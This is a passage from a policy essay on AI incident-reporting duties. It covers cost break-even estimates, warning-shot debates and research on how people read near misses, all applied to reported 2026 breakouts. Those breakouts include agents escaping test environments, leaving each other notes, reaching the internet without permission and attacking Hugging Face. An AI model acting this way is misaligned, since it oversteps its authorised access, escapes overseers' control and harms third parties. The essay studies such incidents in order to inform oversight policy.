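A reporting system can work even when it receives a large number of reports. NASA's confidential aviation reporting program has received more than two million since 1975, roughly 40,000 a year. The nuclear regulator's analysts screened about 19,400 reports to find 169 precursors. However, analysts in both fields knew a good deal about which faults lead to accidents, and an AI agency would have to sort reports with much less of that knowledge.

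Suppose an agency receives 20,000 reports a year, of which ten are serious. The staff who first read them correctly flag nine of the ten and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, or about 400, so only one in 45 flagged reports is serious. If each flagged report takes one investigator a week, the agency needs about eight investigators, which is affordable. If the staff wrongly flag 20% of the non-serious reports instead, it needs about 80. In either case, the agency misses one serious report without knowing which one it is.

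The companies have the same trouble with their own records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked." Hoefer reports that Anthropic took until late September to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. A company that takes two months to detect such an event cannot report it promptly under any trigger.

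### A break-even calculation

If an agency receives *N* reports a year and each costs *c*, counting the work of both the company and the agency, the total is *Nc*. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe. The duty pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least

*Nc* / *L*

At $40,000 each, 500 reports a year would cost $20 million. To break even, the reporting duty would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 2 percentage points, which means preventing one such loss every 50 years on average. For a $100 billion loss, it would have to cut the chance by 0.02 percentage points, or prevent one every 5,000 years on average.

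| Reports a year | Yearly cost | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at $40,000 | $20 million | 2 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| 20,000 at $40,000 | $800 million | 80 points | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| 20,000 at $500 | $10 million | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |

*Reduction in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points, at which a reporting duty pays for itself. All figures are invented.*

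The critics' strongest case is the second row, where the law demands a full report of every minor event. Such a law would have to prevent a billion-dollar disaster in four years out of five to be worth its cost. The third row has just as many reports, but they cost little because they are short.

These figures seem to favor early reporting, at least in the first and third rows, but they leave out the size of the original risk, which limits how much risk a reporting duty can remove. The earlier example, with 40 precursors in ten years, implied a 0.4% chance of catastrophe a year. If such a catastrophe cost $1 billion, preventing every one would save an average of $4 million a year, a fifth of what the 500 reports cost. If it cost $100 billion, the reports would only need to prevent one in 20 to cover their cost.

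Nobody knows what fraction of catastrophes reports would prevent. The closest evidence comes from data breaches. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. If AI reports also reduced the risk of catastrophe by 10%, the $20 million duty would break even on a $1 billion catastrophe only if the yearly chance of that catastrophe was at least 20%. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a yearly chance of 0.2% would be enough.

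There is no particular reason to expect the same 10% reduction from an AI reporting duty. Those laws concerned breaches that had already happened, and identity theft is common enough to count. The reduction may also have come from companies taking more care because they would have to report, rather than from anything the attorneys general did with the reports. An AI reporting duty might make developers more careful too, but the rest of its benefit depends on somebody acting on the reports.

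The calculation is least trustworthy when the assumed loss is very large, because the answer then depends on tiny effects whose direction is a guess. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the $20 million duty only has to cut its yearly chance by two in a million to break even. No study could detect an effect that small, so nobody could show that the duty had failed. The same reasoning would justify hourly reports, or almost any other precaution. It would also justify abolishing the duty, if one thought that leaked reports or distracted engineers raised the risk by three in a million.

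It is more useful to compare reporting with other ways to spend the money. Twenty million dollars a year would pay about 80 specialists at $250,000 each. They could inspect test environments directly, and might prevent more harm than 500 reports would. But inspectors need to know where to look, and they could learn that from a list of recent incidents, so some of the money should probably go to inspection and some to reporting.

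The calculation also leaves out smaller losses. If early reports led companies to fix flaws that would otherwise have caused ten $2 million breaches a year, the savings would cover the duty's $20 million cost even if the duty prevented no catastrophe. This benefit is easier to believe in than the others because estimating it doesn't require forecasting a disaster, and an agency could check it after a few years.

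### Acting on thin evidence or waiting too long

Legislators would like better data before they impose a cost, but that data would come largely from the reports. The International Scientific Report, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, called the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma." If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to reduce the risk at all.

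The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the California report, adds that a premature response can entrench policies that don't work. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law generates evidence that legislators can base later policies on. By November 2026, risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become documented concerns, including models that found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

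This is a good argument for reporting duties in general, but it counts against SB 53's trigger. The law was meant to produce evidence about AI risk, yet on the state's reading it did not require a report of the most important AI incident of its first year. SB 53 does produce other evidence, through published safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, but these describe what a company expects to happen rather than what has happened.

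A reporting duty is also fairly cheap if it turns out to be a mistake. If California required reports of agent breakouts for two years and learned nothing, it would have wasted perhaps $40 million, based on the figures above, and it could repeal the duty. A mistaken ban on training large models would cost far more, and a mistaken decision to wait for harm could be impossible to correct.

Entrenchment is still a danger. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident before anyone had seen whether it worked, and changing it now requires action by three legislatures. Companies also build their monitoring around what a law requires them to count. An early trigger should therefore have a review date and an agency that can change the list of events. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how to triage incident information, and warn that early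 choices will shape how the state manages risk for years.

### Cheaper reports and the warning they give up

Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a fast report would interfere with the response to an event, a company could send a simple notice first and give a fuller account once the event is over or when officials ask. The EU's AI Act already allows an incomplete initial report on a serious incident. A notice might take an hour, so this approach would take little staff time away from the response.

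A short first notice lacks detail when detail would be most useful. Suppose the law had required a notice within 72 hours and a full report 30 days later. OpenAI's notice about its agents' internet access would have been due around May 29, and the full report around June 28, which would have been soon enough because the attack on Hugging Face came about two weeks later. But the full report on the July 5 takeover of the internal service would not have come until August, after the attack. The notice could provide some of the missing detail if it had to include answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the activity has stopped, whether agents reached anything outside the company, and whether the same fault has appeared before.

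Bommasani and colleagues suggest matching the amount of documentation to the severity of the incident. GovAI wants mandatory reports of near misses, but independent investigations only of events that are "sufficiently serious." In October 2026, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, chose a similar filter in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). The ten practices are voluntary, and one is to notify the government. The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outsider is affected. Hoefer explains that the agencies also set up channels for near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

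Limiting reports to "significant" cases would remove most of the trivial ones among the tens of thousands, but it would also let a company leave out a precursor whose importance nobody has recognized yet. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board in June and let the test continue, so they would presumably have put it in the lowest tier. A rule like the root-cause criterion of Gomez and colleagues, which moves an event up a tier when its cause has appeared before, would help only if somebody in the company connects the events.

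**Confidentiality.** Companies may write more candidly if reports stay secret, because they have less to fear from competitors and hackers. But a secret report reaches only the agency, and Anthropic found its own intrusions because OpenAI had made a public disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues propose that agencies share anonymized findings with other developers, which would preserve much of that benefit. Anonymized findings would be less useful to a particular target, since Hugging Face could not have checked its servers for an intruder without knowing roughly what to look for. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws limit what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, although the federal government would lead the response to a national security threat.

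Confidentiality doesn't guarantee reports either. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's confidential reporting program, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* suggests that AI developers are unlikely to be more willing, given how competitive the industry is. Confidentiality probably works better alongside a mandatory duty to report than in place of one.

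**Summaries of minor events.** A developer could report 1,500 escape attempts in one quarterly table, with the number of runs and the conditions of each test. Anthropic already publishes something like this for Opus 5.5. This would take little effort and remove most of the penalty for rigorous testing, since a company that reported many attempts could show that it had deliberately looked for them. A series of these tables would also show trends that might not be visible in single reports.

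But summaries are slow. If OpenAI had put the events of May 26 in a table for the quarter ending June 30, due 15 days later, the state would have received it on July 15, two days after the attack ended. A table also hides rare but important events. An agency could ask for full details of a random sample, but this helps only with common faults. A sample of 50 from the 1,500 attempts would have a 92% chance of including at least one that exploited a particular dangerous flaw if 5% of the attempts did so, but only about a 3% chance if a single attempt did.

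Some proposals would make reports of lesser events voluntary. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends mandatory reports for certain incidents, voluntary reports for the rest, and another channel for the public. It also found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Voluntary reports are useful for learning about unexpected problems, but they are a poor basis for counting incidents.

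Most of these designs work better together than alone. Suppose that of 20,000 events a year, 20 need a full report at $40,000 each, 480 need a brief notice at $2,000 each, and the rest go into quarterly summaries. If five developers each spend $50,000 on every summary, the total is about $2.8 million a year, compared with $800 million for a full report of every event. For a $1 billion loss, the break-even reduction in probability falls from 80 percentage points to less than 0.3. Almost all of the savings come from deciding early which events are minor, and if an event like the message board is misclassified at that point, nobody may read about it until the quarter is over.

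## Warning shots and whether early reports lead to action

A report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act after a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that is visible and alarming enough that it might change what decision-makers do. A precursor, by contrast, is an event on the path to a worse accident, whether or not anyone notices it. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a precursor, but it alarmed only a few engineers and officials. A chatbot that threatened to kill its users but had no means of doing so might alarm a legislature without being a precursor to an accident.

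With a reporting duty, officials can learn of a precursor that would otherwise stay in a company's private records. If the report is confidential, journalists and voters won't hear about it, so officials will have only the report itself to persuade them to act.

The earlier model of which event comes first counted every report as a warning. Suppose instead that officials act on every report of serious harm but on only a fraction *f* of precursor reports. The chance that a catastrophe happens before officials have acted on anything is then

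*k* / (*k* + *a* + *fr*)

With the rates from the first column of that table (*k* and *a* both 0.05, *r* = 1), the chance is 4.5% if officials act on every precursor report, 25% if they act on one in ten, and 45% if they act on one in a hundred. Without any precursor reports it is 50%, so a pre-harm trigger is hardly worth having if officials ignore nearly all the reports it produces.

### The debate over warning shots

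*AI as Normal Technology* expects AI systems to misbehave visibly before they can do serious damage. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum before the Hugging Face breach, gives further reasons to expect this. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might act on them early and clumsily, before its developer changes them. Models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate what it can get away with. The essay also argues that governments are bad at acting on forecasts, but that after a visible failure, advocates can ask them to respond to something that has happened.

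One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thought that catching a model plainly subverting security measures to escape would be enough to persuade people, since it would show the model was both capable and misaligned. Weaker incidents probably would not. The 2026 breakouts fall somewhere in between. The agents at OpenAI were certainly capable, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored.

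The best-known sceptical text, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

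Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person looks calm while checking how the others react, and sees that they look calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that signs of approaching human-level AI will always be like the smoke. When a computer program beat the world's best Go players, for example, anyone could say that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought.

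His essay is about how close such AI is, not about accidents. An agent breaking into another company is a much more definite event than a victory at Go, and nobody disputes that it happened. But OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services disagreed in 2026 about what it meant, so part of his argument still applies.

A reader of the essay replied that people leave the building when an alarm sounds because they have practiced it since childhood. The reader suggested picking some fairly arbitrary sign in advance and training people to respond to it. A reporting trigger that names an event could work in much this way, because officials would not have to decide whether the event was alarming before they did anything about it. (Another reader admitted to normally ignoring fire alarms.)

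In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, after COVID-19 killed tens of millions, they would not coordinate on AI. In early 2021, he had told people to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI, and by his account the effort achieved "approximately nothing." He expects coordination on AI to be harder because an enormous industry wants to continue developing it, while only a few researchers wanted the virus experiments, and because the argument for an AI catastrophe is more abstract.

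Several commenters disagreed. One listed cases in which governments had acted strongly, including the responses to the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug, the securing of former Soviet weapons and the tracking of asteroids. This commenter thought the response depends on factors such as whether the danger could affect decision-makers personally, whether they already have options for responding and how suddenly the harm arrives. Someone who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found it easy to influence. Another commenter thought a warning shot might lead the AI companies to slow down even if no law changed.

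A defender of Nate Soares answered that AI would require governments to perform better than they ever have, so their past successes are little comfort. That may be right about preventing an AI catastrophe, but it is less relevant to a reporting duty, which requires far less of them. An agency that learned in May what OpenAI's agents were doing would only have had to warn a handful of companies. Governments regularly issue such warnings about aircraft parts and contaminated food.

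Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people put too much weight on the warning event itself. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she writes that she drew her conclusion from ChatGPT as soon as it appeared because she had spent years working out what such a system would imply. Other warning shots failed, she writes, because even the experts disagreed at the time about what was happening. If she is right, an agency gets little from early reports unless its staff have already thought about what various events would mean.

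### What disasters change

Political scientists have studied how real disasters affect policy. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes "focusing events," which are sudden, rare and harmful, and can open a period of intense discussion and possible change. Their effects vary over time and across fields.

Much of this research comes from Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, his book *After Disaster* (1997) found that for most disasters, more news coverage and greater damage go along with more attention to the problem, but the internal politics of each field substantially affect what happens next.

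A confidential report of a near miss involves no damage and gets no news coverage, so Birkland's evidence suggests it is unlikely to change what a legislature discusses. An agency set up to read such reports is better placed to act on them because AI incidents are already on its agenda, but it may still need the legislature for money or new powers.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland proposed that governments learn by accumulating experience from several events. This is more encouraging for early reports, because a series of minor incidents could provide experience that would otherwise have to come from disasters. Reiners's *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (2007) notes that the book separates policy change from actual learning. A government can pass a law after a disaster without understanding what happened. Birkland argues that the shift in focus after September 11 helped erode the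 government's capacity to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina later revealed. An alarming AI incident could similarly lead to a law that is aimed at preventing a repeat and draws staff away from preventing a different kind of accident.

### How people read a near miss

People may also take a near miss as proof that they are safe. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

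The way a near miss is described can reverse its effect on how cautious people are. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested how people with varying levels of expertise decide whether to evacuate for a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or drill for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

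Feeling safer after a near miss is usually a mistake. Suppose that agents have left a sealed test environment once in 1,000 runs, and that the firewall behind it has failed in one trial out of ten. The estimated chance of a full escape is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 per run. In the next 100 runs, another agent leaves the environment and the firewall stops it. Agents have now left in 2 of 1,100 runs, and the firewall has failed in 1 of 11 trials, so the estimate becomes 2/1,100 × 1/11, or about 1 in 6,000. The firewall looks slightly more reliable, but the estimated risk of a full escape has risen by about two-thirds. An engineer who remembers only that nothing reached the internet will wrongly conclude that the risk has fallen.

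Other experiments found that near misses make people a little more careful. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments with 841 undergraduates. In each of 400 rounds, a participant chose a house in one of three simulated villages. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck in 1 round out of 100 and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, a disaster struck in 1 round out of 10 and hit 9%, so a house in either risky village had a 0.9% chance of damage per round. The researchers measured how much more often people moved house right after a disaster.

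| What the participant experienced | Rare, large disasters | Frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Own house hit | +53 points | +45 points |
| Neighbors hit, own house spared | +14 points | +8 points |
| Another village hit | No significant change | No significant change |

*Change in the share of participants who moved house, in percentage points, in the experiments that Liang and colleagues combined*

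A near miss had between a sixth and about a quarter of the effect of a direct hit. These participants saw other people's houses destroyed, whereas a blocked AI escape causes no visible damage. Their situation was more like Anthropic's in July 2026, when a breach at a competitor led it to check its own records. The participants also knew the exact odds throughout, so they learned nothing new about the risk from a near miss. An AI agency, by contrast, would read near-miss reports largely to learn the odds.

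Caution after a direct hit often did not last. Liang and colleagues looked separately at the 261 people whose houses were hit at least three times. About a fifth of them moved to the safe village after each hit, but to be hit again, they must have moved back to a risky one.

Evidence from real hurricanes is mixed. Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that a narrow escape may or may not make people more likely to prepare for the next storm. She cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found no "cry wolf" effect in South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Fran approached soon after Hurricane Bertha had missed the state. This finding is mildly reassuring for an agency that expects most of its reports not to be followed by harm.

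The experiments tested individuals, mostly with hypothetical choices, so they can't show how often a trained official would dismiss a report. They do suggest an easy improvement to the reporting form. A company that reports only that "a firewall blocked the connection" describes a disaster that did not occur. If the form also asked what would have happened without the firewall, the company would have to describe the same event as a near-disaster.

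### What followed the breakouts

The Hugging Face breach was a warning shot on almost any definition. Within ten weeks it had produced a good deal of activity.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill | Nothing unless enacted |
| Late July | More than 1,000 AI company employees signed a letter on pacing AI development | Nothing binding |
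| July and August | OpenAI paused some training | A voluntary pause |
| August 3 | Leaders of a House subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its data | Answers and records about a past event |
| August 10 | 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and called for hearings | Nothing binding |
| August 21 | OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 | Nothing unless enacted |
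| Late September | Six companies signed a White House accord | Controls and audits, by agreement |
| September 30 | A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" | Nothing binding |

*Main political and corporate responses to the agent breakouts, July to September 2026*

The companies went further than the legislatures. The Next Web reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, though research and customer products continued. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI paused some work on a model called Astra until it had better security, and that the company said its new safeguards caused "great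 cost and delays to frontier research."

A company could exaggerate an incident like this for publicity. Scott Alexander doubts that OpenAI did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that a company would hardly invent an incident that forced it to stop training, though he acknowledges that OpenAI might have needed to rearrange its computers anyway. In other ways, OpenAI seemed to carry on as before. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington pushing for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack.

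The employees' letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." According to Astral Codex Ten, the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Alexander, thinks the letter's main purpose was to create common knowledge that many people in the industry would slow down if everyone else did. Yudkowsky said a fire alarm has the same function. A letter with over 1,000 signatures usually takes time to organize, so the breach may have helped it along without causing it.

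In 2022, a commenter on Nate Soares's post mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The letter suggests that 7% was too low, although many of its signatories had probably been worried for years.

Democrats and Republicans both raised concerns but did not agree on a response. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, reports that House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during tests. At the Senate hearing, which Altman declined to attend, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause: "If you break it, you pay for it" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Such liability begins only after damage occurs. Roll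 Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Fischer and Presta write that under the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits.

No legislature appears to have enacted a new pre-harm trigger by early December 2026. On November 30, Fischer and Presta described California's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow. The deception category remained the only pre-harm trigger in the three state laws. California's legislature passed other AI bills that OpenAI supported. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) names four, which cover independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. As he describes them, none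 changes what a developer must report.

OpenAI's request also became narrower in one respect. In August it asked for a rule on conduct that "could" get past another organization's security. By September, Lehane was asking for prompt notice to affected parties after a model had got past their security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed something. That would help a victim like Hugging Face find out sooner, but it would not cover any of the early signs in May, June and July. Lehane also wanted federal rules for reporting other serious incidents, which OpenAI had not yet defined.

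Four or five months is a short time for a legislature to act. Another commenter on the 2022 post said that activists in other fields expect to spend six to ten years getting a significant reform enacted. The lack of a new law by December is therefore weak evidence that the warning had no effect. It is stronger evidence that a warning shot can't be relied on to produce a law quickly, which matters if the next serious incident could come within a year.

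Alexander criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from the breach. By Alexander's account, Cowen concluded that the danger must be smaller than feared because the first case was mild. Alexander compares this to feeling reassured about Pearl Harbor because the first bomb hit an empty part of a ship. Alexander is mostly right. A mild first case is some evidence of how bad such events tend to be, but people already knew from ordinary hacking how much damage an intruder can do. If Alexander reports it fairly, Cowen's conclusion closely resembles the judgments of the NASA staff who rated a near miss like a success.

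### Public alarm and private reports

The reaction in 2026 is poor evidence of what officials would do with a confidential report. Hugging Face, a named victim, had already announced the attack, journalists had a dramatic story, and elected officials had a reason to be seen responding. None of these conditions would have applied to a short report about agents leaving each other notes in May.

Public information does not guarantee attention either. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several events from the preceding nine months that drew much less reaction. In April, Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions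 of records. That did far more harm than the Hugging Face breach, so the amount of damage can't explain which event people noticed. The essay calls warning shots "engineered, human creations" and suggests that the July events succeeded partly because the companies themselves stressed their importance.

This is one writer's impression of a few cases, and the essay admits that the novelty of OpenAI's breach may also have played a part. If that impression is even partly right, a company that files a report can strongly influence whether readers take it seriously, and the company usually has an interest in making the event sound routine.

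The closest thing to a confidential report in the 2026 record happened inside OpenAI. Staff understood the systems better than any state official would, yet they let the June test continue. They were also under pressure to finish their work, which an official would not face.

Officials might in some ways be more likely than the public to act on a warning. In Latané and Darley's experiment, students who were alone in the room usually reported the smoke. A single office with a legal duty to respond to each report is in a similar position, since it can't assume that somebody else will respond. But a developer may have to report one event to several offices, and if each waits to see whether another is worried, they could behave more like the groups of three.

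### Agreeing on the response in advance

*Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding how to respond before a warning shot happens, because panic, commercial incentives and wishful thinking distort the decision afterward. For reporting, this means attaching a response to each trigger. Several people have proposed responses, which vary widely in severity.

An investigation is the mildest of these responses. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) wants the government to evaluate the systemic failures behind the breakouts to inform regulation. A law could require an inquiry whenever a listed event occurs, whether or not anyone is alarmed.

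Other proposals would slow or stop AI development. The kill switch bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). An official would still have to decide when to use that power and, judging by the experiments, would probably hesitate. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and The Next Web reports that he wants a pause mechanism in national law.

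A law could also bar a company from resuming a particular kind of test until it had shown that a fix worked. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about when it restarted its hacking tests in July, so it could probably have satisfied such a rule if written evidence were enough. A live trial would have been harder to pass, because a few days of closely watched runs might have revealed the agents' new route onto the internet before they attacked Hugging Face.

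Automatic responses have a serious drawback because they make reporting more expensive for the company. In the earlier example with a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery, reporting was cheaper than silence only if concealment would cost the company more than a further $44 million. If each report also leads to a pause that costs $50 million, that threshold rises to $494 million. The prospect of a pause would also strengthen the company's incentive to run fewer demanding tests.

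A pause that binds only one company may do little to reduce the danger if its competitors continue. Alexander guesses that removing any single developer would slow the field by less than 10%. A Google DeepMind employee cited by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. This objection applies less to pausing one faulty test environment than to pausing training, because the narrower pause is meant to stop that environment's agents from attacking somebody, which does not require slowing the whole field.

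Severe consequences would also increase the pressure to narrow the trigger. California's legislators removed or weakened most of SB 53's pre-harm triggers, even though these triggers required only a report. If each report had automatically stopped a company's work, the opposition would have been stronger and partly justified. An automatic rule would treat an agent that nearly reached a hospital's systems the same as one that tried to bypass a restriction in a test designed to see whether it would.

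These objections apply much less to automatic responses that impose little burden. A law could require an official to read each urgent report within two days, decide whether to warn other developers, and record the reasons in writing. The company would lose nothing, and the official could not ignore a report without explaining why. Pauses could remain a matter of judgment, except perhaps when the same fault appears a second time, as happened at OpenAI in June.
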